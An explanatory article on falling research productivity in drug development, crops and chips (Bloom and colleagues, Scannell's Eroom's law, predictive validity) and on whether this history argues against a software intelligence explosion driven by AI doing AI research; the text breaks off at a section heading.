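# Declining research productivity in drugs and crops, and what it implies for AI that improves itself

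## What research productivity is and why forecasters of AI cite it

Research productivity is research output divided by research effort, or the progress a field makes per researcher or per dollar. In drug development, crop breeding and chip making it has fallen for decades, and companies and governments have sustained progress largely by spending more. People who forecast AI cite these records when asking whether AI systems that do AI research will speed up or slow down if each advance takes more research than the last.

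Each improvement to an AI system has two opposing effects on further progress. It adds research labour, because the better system can do more of the work or do it faster. But it also makes the next improvement harder, because it uses up one of the easier steps. If the added labour outweighs the added difficulty, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, without more or better chips. The history of drugs and crops provides evidence about the difficulty but hardly any about the labour, so people can agree on the history and still disagree about AI.

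### Growth as a product of two numbers

Much of the debate relies on a piece of accounting by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. These four economists split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation holds by definition, because research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers. If 100 engineers raise battery storage capacity by 5 percent a year, their research productivity is 0.05 percentage points per engineer. If 400 engineers achieve the same 5 percent a year twenty years later, research productivity has fallen to 0.0125 points, a quarter of what it was. Had it held steady, the 400 engineers would be raising capacity by 20 percent a year. Constant growth from rising effort therefore counts as a decline in research productivity, even though someone who looked only at the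 batteries would see smooth progress.

Research output has to be measured in some unit, and the choice of unit affects the results. Bloom and colleagues define an *idea* so that a constant flow of ideas gives constant percentage growth. By this definition, going from 100 units of capacity to 105 takes as many ideas as going from 200 to 210. A team that adds five units every year therefore has falling research productivity, even if its members find the work no harder than before. The economists call the definition a convenience and remark that a more accurate title for their study might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

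They measure the input, *research effort*, usually as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. *Wage deflation*, as this is called, turns a budget into an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired. A lab that spends $30 million when a skilled worker earns $100,000 has 300 effective researchers. If both figures double, it still has 300. Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. This method gives less weight to less able recruits, because they earn less, so it already accounts for a field running short of talent.

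Adjusting research spending only for consumer prices would make rising wages look like falling productivity. Wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so a lab with a fixed staff of 300 spends more inflation-adjusted dollars every year. Its progress per dollar would fall even if those people kept producing the same growth. The best-known drug series counts approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar, so part of its fall may only reflect rising pay.

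The *half-life* of research productivity is the number of years it takes to fall by half. In the invented battery example, it is ten years. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate that it is 10.3 years. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year.

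A whole economy has no single product to count, so economists generally use *total factor productivity*, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs. When it rises, the economy is getting more out of the same workers and machines. Economists often treat the rise as a measure of better technology, but it can also have other causes, such as workers moving from badly run firms to well-run ones.

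### From patents to growth rates

The early evidence came from patents. In 1935 the sociologist Robert Merton observed that American patents had barely kept pace with population since 1885, and he suspected that technical progress was slowing. Others raised the same concern in the 1950s and again in the 1970s, when patents granted in the United States fell while research spending grew.

In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1990) called the 1970s decline in patents granted a bureaucratic mirage. From year to year, the number of patents granted followed the number of patent examiners much more closely than the number of applications. Grants dipped sharply in 1979 because the Patent Office had no budget to print the patents it had approved.

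No budget crisis could explain the longer trend. From the mid-1950s to 1987, company research grew by about 5 percent a year after inflation and basic research in universities by about 8 percent, while Americans' patent applications stayed roughly flat. Griliches still did not conclude that returns were diminishing. Dealing with the patent system had become more expensive, so inventors may have stopped patenting minor inventions, which would have raised the average patent's value. Price indexes may also have understated the rising cost of doing science, though he recognized that this rising cost might itself be diminishing returns. An error of 3 to 4 percent a year in the indexes would remove most of the decline in patents relative to research. He thought any narrow field should run down eventually, but that researchers move on to new ones. He was fairly optimistic and left the question unresolved.

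In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the 2017 study, challenged a model that Paul Romer had published in 1990. In Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones pointed out that the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987, but that growth had not increased remotely as much. He changed the model so that each researcher contributes less to growth as the stock of ideas gets larger. A parameter, now often written β, sets how fast that contribution shrinks.

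Bloom and colleagues later extended the comparison back to the 1930s. By the 2000s, American research effort had risen 23-fold and growth in total factor productivity had slowed by a factor of somewhat less than two. Together, these changes mean research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. Nearly all of the decline comes from the rise in effort, so most of it would remain even if growth returned to its old rate.

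In the late 1990s, several economists argued that research productivity could be constant for each product even if it was falling in national totals. Suppose an economy has ten times as many researchers as before but also ten times as many products to improve. Each product then has the same number of researchers as before, so if it also improves at the same rate, its research productivity hasn't changed. National totals cannot rule this out, so economists had to study individual fields, which is the main reason the studies of chips, crops and medicines exist. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in virtually every case they examined. Among companies listed on the stock market, where the data are rougher, they found it falling in more than 85 percent of their sample.

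The newest challenge, from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, again uses patents. They object that nobody in this line of work observes ideas directly. A study that defines ideas by the growth they produce cannot distinguish a shortage of ideas from ideas that have stopped turning into growth. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private firms with employees, and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which much of the earlier work relied on, but it rose there too once they weighted patents by quality. They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research later got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s the figure was about 4.8 percent. However, the growth that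 firms achieved apart from their own patents weakened.

Griliches's warning that patents are an elastic yardstick applies to this result too, so patents may not be good enough to prove a rise either. Fort and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that if patents had become more trivial, the link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales per worker should have weakened, and it did not. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Their own data reproduce the fall in growth per researcher, but their result reopens the question of what caused it.

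### The inference from falling productivity to AI

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this history to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average human. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and later ones take hours or days. As evidence, he cites the fall in approved drugs per billion dollars, from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and slower growth in crop yields despite larger research budgets. His closest example to AI is computer chips. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity per round of self-improvement becomes a large one over many rounds.

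Thorstad thinks AI researchers could not escape the decline in research productivity that affects human ones, because the easier ideas are found first and those that remain are harder for any researcher to find. He grants that some of the difficulty for humans lies in mastering an ever larger body of knowledge, which AI systems are very good at.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, had already reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*. He argued that scientific progress had been linear even though the resources behind it grew exponentially. This is bleaker than the economists' picture, because linear progress means a falling percentage growth rate. In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he attributed the idea of an explosion to a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving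 systems behave.

Spelled out, the inference from the historical record to a slowdown in AI needs four premises, and each calls for a different test.

1. **Research productivity fell in the fields that economists have measured.** The drug and crop records are the first test, and a comparison with other fields shows whether those two are typical.
2. **It fell because ideas got harder to find.** Stricter regulation, wasted money or a change in what researchers were aiming at could produce the same curve. The reasons why each new drug came to cost more are the most direct check, and the crop record raises the same issue.
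3. **AI research is alike in the relevant respects.** Judging this takes a comparison of what drove the decline in drugs and crops with what limits work on AI.
4. **Added AI labour will not make up for the fall.** This one is partly a matter of calculation: first a simple model of self-improvement, then estimates of the returns to research in AI software, and then the recorded pace of AI progress.

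The conclusion depends on all four premises. Rejecting any one of them defeats this argument against acceleration, but it doesn't show that AI progress will accelerate.

The fourth premise has the least historical support. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, and leaves open how much research AI systems could supply. The drug and crop records are compatible with a thousandfold increase in research labour. Thorstad has other reasons to expect a slowdown, including bottlenecks (if a tenth of a process cannot go any faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold) and the physical limits on chips. These may be good reasons, but they need separate evidence.

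In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Holden Karnofsky accepts the history. He thinks ideas naturally get harder to find and expects stagnation by default. In his view, the main thing that can hold it off is enough growth in the number of minds looking for ideas, and advanced AI could supply so many that innovation explodes. Karnofsky is close to Thorstad on the first two premises but takes the opposite view on the fourth.

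Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents a more quantitative version of the optimistic case, comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. The software probably improves faster, which in the report's model is enough for progress to accelerate after AI takes over the research. Forethought expects a fixed supply of computing power and the months needed to train each new system to slow progress.

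Chips look less discouraging on the same comparison than on their 18-fold figure alone, because transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent.

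## Measuring drugs approved per research dollar

The claim that research productivity has fallen relies heavily on one data series, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research. Jack Scannell and three colleagues published it in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They found that the number fell about 80-fold between 1950 and 2010 after adjustment for inflation, halving roughly every nine years. They called this *Eroom's law*, reversing the name in Moore's law, which describes the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Their chart has a logarithmic scale, so a steady rate of decline appears as a straight line. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* reproduced an updated version.

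An 80-fold fall over sixty years is about 6.3 halvings, which gives a half-life of about 9.5 years, or a decline of roughly 7 percent a year. A half-life of exactly nine years would give a fall of about 100-fold. *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell for the OECD, describes the fall as "roughly a hundredfold", which is the same curve with different rounding.

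The later fall comes almost entirely from rising spending, since the number of drugs approved moved between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010. This can be checked against the membership survey of PhRMA (2022), the trade association of large drug companies in the United States, whose members spent $3.2 billion on research in 1983 and $50.7 billion in 2010, a 16-fold rise. Consumer prices rose 2.2-fold over the same years, so inflation-adjusted spending grew about sevenfold. If the number of drugs approved each year stayed flat, that growth alone implies a half-life of about 9.5 years, the same as for the full series.

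So the number of drugs approved per research dollar almost certainly fell. Estimates of how far it fell, and whether the fall has ended, depend on what counts as a drug, whose spending is included, how one adjusts for inflation and how long research takes to lead to an approval.

### What counts as a new drug

The series counts *new molecular entities*, meaning drugs whose active substance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved before. The count here includes new biological products, such as antibodies, which the FDA lists separately in its tables. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, including 12 biologics.

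SCI, a society for the chemical industry, notes that the list of 46 leaves out vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies, which a different FDA centre handles. Adding that centre's novel products brings the 2025 total to 58. One of the 46 is an antibody that protects infants from a respiratory virus, but a vaccine against the same virus would not have made the list. The drug centre's count also excludes the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which may be the most valuable medical products of their decade.

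Some of the drugs counted are similar to older ones. The FDA says it classes certain products as new molecular entities for administrative purposes even though their active parts closely resemble those of approved drugs. The 2025 list also includes Keytruda Qlex, which combines an enzyme with the antibody in Keytruda, a cancer drug sold since 2014.

New uses for an existing drug add nothing to the count, but the trials for them cost money. The antibiotic Blujepa won approval for urinary infections and later for gonorrhoea, but it still counts as one drug. A company that spends more of its budget on new uses for its existing drugs will therefore look less productive, even if patients benefit.

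These choices matter little for the long decline. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them only in China. Even that count is just 1.7 times the FDA drug centre's figure. A change of definition that large could account for less than one of the six halvings. But it could easily matter for the period since 2010, when the ratio has changed much less.

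### Whose spending goes into the total

Scannell and his colleagues counted approvals from all companies but research spending only by PhRMA members. They acknowledged the mismatch and estimated that since 2004 the whole industry had been spending 30 to 40 percent more than the members. Correcting for this would lower approvals per dollar at the end of the series by about a quarter. If non-members accounted for a smaller share of spending in the early decades, the true fall was somewhat steeper than 80-fold.

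The survey also excludes research that the foreign divisions of foreign-owned members carry out outside the United States, though it includes what American members spend abroad. A drug that a Swiss company develops mostly in Basel can therefore count as one approval even though the survey includes only part of its cost.

PhRMA's members spent $102.3 billion on research in 2021, but nearly 13 percent of that went to studies of drugs already on the market, which cannot lead to a new drug. Work before the first test in humans took less than 15 percent, and the three phases of clinical trials took about half. Research spending in this series is therefore largely the cost of testing candidates in people, so the curve reflects more than how hard it is to have ideas.

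The mismatch has probably grown. In *Comprehensive measurement of biopharmaceutical R&D investment*, Chandra, Drum and colleagues (2024) added up spending by 4,191 public and private companies worldwide and got $276 billion for 2021, about 2.7 times the PhRMA figure. The data company Evaluate estimated $238 billion. The drug company Janssen funded the 2024 study, and the industry has an interest in showing how much it invests, but the study's method is open to inspection. For companies with no products yet, which accounted for 26 percent of the total, it counted the entire annual loss, or the capital raised, as research.

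The worldwide total can't simply replace the smaller PhRMA number, because it includes companies whose drugs may never reach the FDA. About 15 percent of it comes from companies based in Asia and the Pacific. It also includes the foreign research that PhRMA leaves out, and that research has always existed. Some of the difference between a gap of 30 to 40 percent and one of 170 percent is therefore due to definitions. But small companies have become more important, and the usual ratio counts their approvals without counting their costs.

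PhRMA's membership also changes. InfluenceWatch reports that PhRMA expelled 22 members under a minimum research requirement introduced in 2017, and that AbbVie, one of the largest drug companies, decided to leave at the end of 2022. Members spent nearly $101 billion on R&D in 2022, according to Ulrich's (2024) Senate testimony for PhRMA, and about $96 billion in 2023, according to Statista's *R&D expenditure of the U.S. pharma industry* (2024). AbbVie's departure could explain the whole drop, so the survey is a poor guide to spending after 2021.

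### Adjusting for pay, and for the years research takes

Scannell's series adjusts for inflation but not for the faster rise in skilled pay. If skilled pay rose 1.5 percent a year faster than prices from 1950 to 2010, the gap would compound to a factor of about 2.4. Most of the decline would remain, since the 80-fold fall per dollar would become a 33-fold fall per researcher, with a half-life of about 12 years.

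Bloom and colleagues did the calculation from 1970 onward, using actual wages and the PhRMA survey. By 2007, drugs approved per effective researcher had fallen 11-fold, which implies a half-life of a little under 11 years. By 2014, the fall since 1970 was only fivefold, and they report a half-life of 20 years for the full period.

The last seven years of data, not the wage adjustment, account for most of the gap between Scannell's half-life of nine years and their 20. Approvals were low in 2007 and high in 2014, while members' spending rose by only 11 percent over those years, even before any adjustment for wages. Ending the data in 2007 instead of 2014 would change the half-life by almost a factor of two.

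They report that research effort rose ninefold and that it grew by 6.0 percent a year over the whole period, but growth at that rate from 1970 to 2014 would produce a rise of about 13-fold. A ninefold rise at that rate would take about 37 years, ending in 2007, but they do not state which years the ninefold figure covers. Effort rose a great deal on either reading, so the discrepancy affects the exact size of the result but not its direction.

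The basic series divides each year's approvals by the same year's spending, although the research behind a newly approved drug may have begun a decade or more earlier. Scannell and his colleagues tried a five-year delay, and the decline looked much the same. When spending grows at a steady rate, using the figure from five years earlier raises every year's ratio by the same proportion, so the rate of decline stays the same. The delay matters when spending growth speeds up or slows down, and both have happened since 2007.

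### How changes in the law show up in the curve

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in several countries, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of drugs approved per research dollar dropped in the years that followed. Part of the drop reflects a change in what was being counted, because the earlier counts include drugs that nobody had shown to be effective. As Scannell points out in the OECD essay, many productivity measures treat approvals today and in the 1960s as equivalent, even though they are not.

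Approvals per research dollar also rose for a few years in the 1990s, without any matching improvement in the laboratories. A 1992 law had let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review applications faster, and approvals jumped as the agency cleared its backlog. New HIV drugs also contributed a little. Griliches had found a similar effect in patents, where the number granted rose and fell with the number of examiners. Backlogs matter less now. The FDA met its deadlines for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025.

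Neither law can account for the whole curve. Even if the 1962 rules had immediately halved the number of approvals per dollar, that would be only one halving out of more than six. Bloom and colleagues begin their series eight years after the amendment and still find an 11-fold fall by 2007. A rule that became stricter every year could lower approvals per dollar more than a single law could, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether that caused the decline.

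### The ratio since 2010

The original data end in 2010, and the decline seems to have stopped at about the same time, an irony that Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) point out in *Journal Club*, a discussion published by a venture capital firm. The paper they discuss, *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) by Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, examines the years after the decline stopped and finds a modest upturn. Approvals used to run at 20 to 30 a year and have roughly doubled. The FDA counts an average of about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025, ranging from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018.

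Flat spending also helped. PhRMA members spent $47.9 billion in 2007 and $51.6 billion in 2013, a small fall after inflation. Data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which adjusts for inflation with its own price index, show a similar pause. FRED's table *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* puts drug research investment in the United States at $66.3 billion in 2007 and $65.4 billion in 2010, both in 2017 dollars. By 2021, however, PhRMA members were spending almost twice as much as in 2013.

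A five-year delay between spending and approvals allows the PhRMA-based ratio to extend to 2025, because that year's approvals are divided by 2020 spending. The ratios here are in 2025 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. For 2010, dividing 20 to 30 approvals by 2005 spending gives 0.30 to 0.46 drugs per billion dollars. The ratio was 0.72 for 2017 to 2019 and 0.47 for 2023 to 2025, with 0.41 in 2025 alone. On this measure, research productivity roughly doubled, then lost most of the gain once approvals were divided by the larger budgets of the late 2010s.

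Scannell likewise told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) still put the cost of an approved drug at 100 times its 1950 level, the same multiple that Scannell gives for 2010.

Wider measures of spending make it uncertain whether the decline has ended. If the whole industry spent 35 percent more than PhRMA members in 2010, the middle of the range that Scannell and his colleagues gave, the ratio for that year, without any delay, was between 0.20 and 0.30. With the worldwide total from Chandra and colleagues, it was 0.15 in 2021. These figures suggest that research productivity kept falling after 2010, though they aren't fully comparable because the later total covers more kinds of company and more countries. Still, the upturn is small enough that such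 differences in coverage could erase it.

BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024* cites Evaluate's figure of nearly $288 billion for worldwide R&D spending in 2024. The research firm Hardman & Co puts R&D spending by the 46 largest drug companies at $201 billion in 2025. The top 20 spent $172 billion of that, up from $167 billion in 2024. The table compares these totals with the FDA's approvals for the same year.

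| Year | Whose spending | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Drugs approved | Drugs per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | PhRMA members | 122 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 2021 | Worldwide, Chandra and colleagues | 328 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 2024 | Worldwide, Evaluate's figure in BioSpace | 296 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 2024 | 20 largest companies, Hardman & Co | 171 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 20 largest companies, Hardman & Co | 172 | 46 | 0.27 |
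| 2025 | 46 largest companies, Hardman & Co | 201 | 46 | 0.23 |

The latest ratio is therefore about 0.23 drugs per billion dollars using the broadest spending total for 2025, and a worldwide total would make it lower. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet. The change from 2024 to 2025 is too small to mean much, and the sources disagree about whether spending rose or fell. Hardman & Co found a rise, but BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports a fall among the 16 largest companies, from $165 billion to $159.1 billion. Some of the movement comes from accounting. When a company writes off a failed project that it had bought, the loss can count as research expense, so companies can appear to have done less research in a year with fewer write-offs.

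Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose, partly because companies turned towards rare diseases. Half of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025 had orphan status, which the FDA gives to drugs for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. These drugs may greatly help the people who take them, but if each approval were weighted by the number of patients, the recovery after 2010 would look weaker or disappear.

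In *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), Fernald and colleagues examined whether the recovery would last. They combined the accounts of the 200 largest drug companies with data on approvals and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. They found that research costs had stabilized, but at more than $3.5 billion per novel drug (fewer than 0.29 drugs per billion dollars), and that too many candidates were still failing in late trials. They concluded that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive". The IQVIA Institute's newer data also show that earlier gains in the productivity of clinical programs did not hold in 2025, as trials took longer and the gaps between them grew by three months.

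### Whether counting drugs misleads

Counting approved drugs gives a cure the same weight as a marginal improvement. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes. If the average drug had become 80 times as valuable since 1950, the industry would be as productive as it was then, but the count would not reflect this.

Drug companies prospered for most of the decline. According to the OECD essay, financial returns stayed high until about 2000 because profits grew fast enough to cover the rising cost of research. Since then returns have fallen to roughly the level of other industries. The industry's net income was about twice its research spending in the early 1960s but is now less than its research spending. The consulting firm Deloitte expects a return of 7.0 percent on the late-stage drugs of the companies it followed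 in 2025, but only 2.9 percent without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. Profits also depend on prices and patents, so they are a doubtful measure of what research achieves for patients. They do suggest that the value of a drug to its maker rose for decades while the number of drugs per research dollar fell.

Bloom and colleagues tried to measure health directly by estimating the years of life saved from a given disease. They multiply three numbers: the share of all deaths the disease causes, the average years of life lost per death from it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If cancer caused a quarter of deaths, each cancer death took 12 years of life on average, and the cancer death rate fell by 2 percent, the gain would be 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. They count years saved rather than percentage growth because life expectancy tends to rise by a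 steady number of years per decade.

Data on research spending for each disease are hard to obtain, so the number of scientific publications about the disease serves as the research input. A narrower measure counts only publications that report clinical trials.

| Disease | Period | Rise in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
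|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Productivity fell in all six cases, so the decline isn't limited to counts of drugs. The size of the fall is much less certain. For cancer as a whole, productivity fell 1.2-fold if research effort is measured by publications and 4.8-fold if it is measured by trials. Both figures use the same years of life saved, so the entire gap comes from the choice of input. The number of trials rose about 14-fold, while the number of publications rose only 3.5-fold. We can't tell from the data which better measures research effort, and the amount of work behind a publication can also vary.

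For both cancer series, research productivity rose substantially from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each cancer trial published in 1985 was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from around 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, at least in some areas, ideas may get easier to find before they get harder to find. Productivity in a young field may therefore not be falling yet, though the evidence is only two overlapping examples.

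The timing of that peak may not be reliable. The cancer figures use deaths within five years of diagnosis, and if doctors find tumours earlier, more patients survive five years even if none of them dies any later. The spread of breast screening could therefore have temporarily inflated the apparent gains. The heart disease figures avoid this problem by using the death rate among people aged 55 to 64, but that rate also falls when fewer people smoke, which owes little to recent trials.

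A more optimistic reading comes from Wills and Lipkus (2020), in *Structural Approach to Assessing the Innovativeness of New Drugs*. They judged drugs by their chemical structure at the time of approval. Most small drug molecules contain rings of atoms. Wills and Lipkus stripped away the side chains and kept the rings and the links between them, together with the chemical elements in them, and called this the *scaffold*. Ignoring the elements as well leaves the *shape*. They then sorted 1,089 drugs into three groups:

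- *Pioneers* (511 drugs) have a shape that no earlier approved drug had.
- *Settlers* (201) have a known shape but a new scaffold.
- *Colonists* (377) have a shape and scaffold that were both already in use.

Pioneers usually made up 30 to 50 percent of these approvals between 1980 and 2000, and 60 to 80 percent in the decade before the study. The new structures also seem to have medical value. Among drugs approved from 2013 to 2019, about 28 percent of those with a Pioneer had the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" status, compared with about 11 percent of the others. That status requires early evidence of a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Wills and Lipkus conclude that innovation has sped up.

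Their evidence is a fair objection to the idea that companies now mostly produce copies of old drugs, but it offsets little of the long decline in research productivity. If the share of Pioneers rose from 40 to 70 percent, counting only Pioneers would raise recent output by a factor of 1.75 relative to the past, which isn't enough to make up for one halving of productivity. Structural novelty is also a loose measure, as they recognize, because two shapes can differ by a single atom in a ring, and a useful change to a side chain isn't counted. The method can't be applied to biologics, which made up about a quarter of the FDA's novel drugs in 2025.

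## Finding out why each drug came to cost more

In the paper that named Eroom's law, Scannell and his colleagues argued that a good explanation of the decline needs a cause that was large enough to produce an 80-fold fall and that acted steadily for sixty years. The 1962 amendment alone does not meet either condition.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes: competition from older drugs that already work well, stricter regulators, overspending, and too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening. Each cause's effect could be fairly modest, because the effects multiply. If four independent causes each tripled the cost of a new drug, the cost would rise 81-fold. But they didn't measure how much each cause contributed, so their ranking of the causes is a judgement.

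### The four causes

They call competition from old drugs the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles, the old records were free, and nobody ever tired of them. Ulcer drugs are one of their examples. Pills that reduce stomach acid work well and now cost very little, so a new kind of ulcer drug that might once have earned billions would find few buyers today, even if it were no harder to discover.

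In the later OECD essay, Scannell still considers this arguably the most important cause. Once a patent expires, the price of generic versions often falls to about a tenth of the branded price. Generics have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent now.

Old drugs can also make research more expensive. Suppose a new drug helps 60 percent of patients and a placebo helps 10 percent. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 10 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the trial instead compares the new drug with an old one that helps 50 percent, it needs nearly 400 in each group. Regulators often accept a comparison with placebo, so not every new drug needs the larger trial, but doctors and insurers may want to see the new drug tested against the old one before they switch.

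Companies can avoid competing with old drugs by moving to diseases that have no good treatments. *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011) examined more than 28,000 compounds that companies had investigated since 1990 and found that investment was concentrating in areas where candidates were more likely to fail. Scannell gives antibiotics and antidepressants as examples of areas that companies left. Nearly all antibiotics came out before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Much of the remaining demand is for drugs against diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, which have resisted treatment for decades.

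Competition from old drugs could explain why the decline has been steady, since the stock of old drugs keeps growing. It fits the timing less well, because approvals per dollar had been falling since 1950, when there were far fewer good drugs to compete with, and health systems began to favour generics only in the 1980s.

Regulators also became stricter. Scannell and his colleagues argue that each drug disaster leads to new requirements, which agencies rarely remove later. This gradual build-up fits a steady decline in productivity better than a single law does. Agencies also have less reason to accept a new drug's side effects when patients already have a safe treatment. Some of the strictness that lowered productivity also protected patients. Scannell notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s used many patients as "experimental material", which may have sped up discovery but would not be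 allowed now.

Companies may have overspent because high returns and a large reward for being first to market encouraged them to keep adding staff and projects, even though managers couldn't tell which projects would work. Waste alone can't explain the rise in cost per drug, because almost 99 percent of the spending in 2010 would have to have achieved nothing. Spending growth paused around 2010 and approvals rose in the following years, which gives the idea some support, although those drugs came partly from earlier research.

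The remaining cause is a change in how researchers look for drugs. They used to give chemicals to animals or patients and watch for a benefit. Later, more of them started with a *target*, usually a protein thought to drive the disease, and searched large collections of molecules for one that binds to it. Scannell and his colleagues think companies overestimated how much this would improve a drug's chances of working in patients. A molecule can bind its target well and still do little for a disease with many causes.

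### Better tools and worse results

The tools of drug discovery improved enormously while the industry's productivity fell. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) also reports that the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a target had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

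Yet according to the 2012 paper, the share of small-molecule drugs (ordinary chemical compounds rather than biologics) that succeeded in clinical trials stayed about the same. Scannell and Bosley instead report that drug candidates fail more often than they did in the 1970s.

They explain the contrast with *predictive validity*, which is how closely a laboratory test's ranking of drug candidates matches how well they would work in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

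In their model, every candidate has a score on the laboratory test and a true score in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. The lab advances candidates whose test score is above a cut-off, and it has chosen correctly if the true score is also above its own cut-off. Screening more candidates lets the lab be pickier. If it screens a thousand molecules for each one it advances, rather than a hundred, it can take the top thousandth instead of the top hundredth.

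Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients and that the lab advances the top hundredth. The model then gives these results:

| Correlation between test and patients | Share of candidates the lab advances | Share of those that would work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% |

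When the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the lab has to screen about ten times as many candidates to make up for it. When it drops from 0.2 to 0.1, even 100 times as many aren't enough. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small, or wouldn't be able to detect it.

Adding tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones either. In another of their calculations, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, the lab screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds, compared with ten for a perfect test. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. Candidates that pass the single test are also more likely to be good than those that pass the weaker sets.

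Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity fell because companies stopped using the best disease models once those models had led to good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people, and once those drugs were cheap, companies had little reason to use the models again. Researchers kept using poor models of Alzheimer's and advanced cancer because they had nothing better. The rise in approvals after 2010 fits this account, since genetics helped researchers build better models of some rare diseases and cancer subtypes.

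Companies also have weak incentives to build better disease models. A strong patent can protect a new molecule, but if a new model helps a company find a mechanism that works in patients, competitors can use that mechanism without having paid for the model. Scannell points to cancer, where about 1,500 compounds were in human trials as of 2018 and had been chosen with models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

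The model shows that a small decline in predictive validity could have cancelled out huge technical gains, but that this happened is still a hypothesis. To measure predictive validity precisely, researchers would have to give people large numbers of candidate drugs, including ones that laboratory tests had rejected.

The trial record also limits how much of the increase worse tests can explain. The cost of an approved drug is the spending per candidate that enters trials, divided by the share of candidates that succeed. If that share stayed flat, spending per candidate rose 80-fold, and if it halved, spending still rose 40-fold. Worse tests might raise that spending too, because labs would have to screen more molecules for each one they advance. But early laboratory work is a small part of research budgets, so most of the increase probably came from later stages, above all the trials.

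### Whether the easy discoveries ran out

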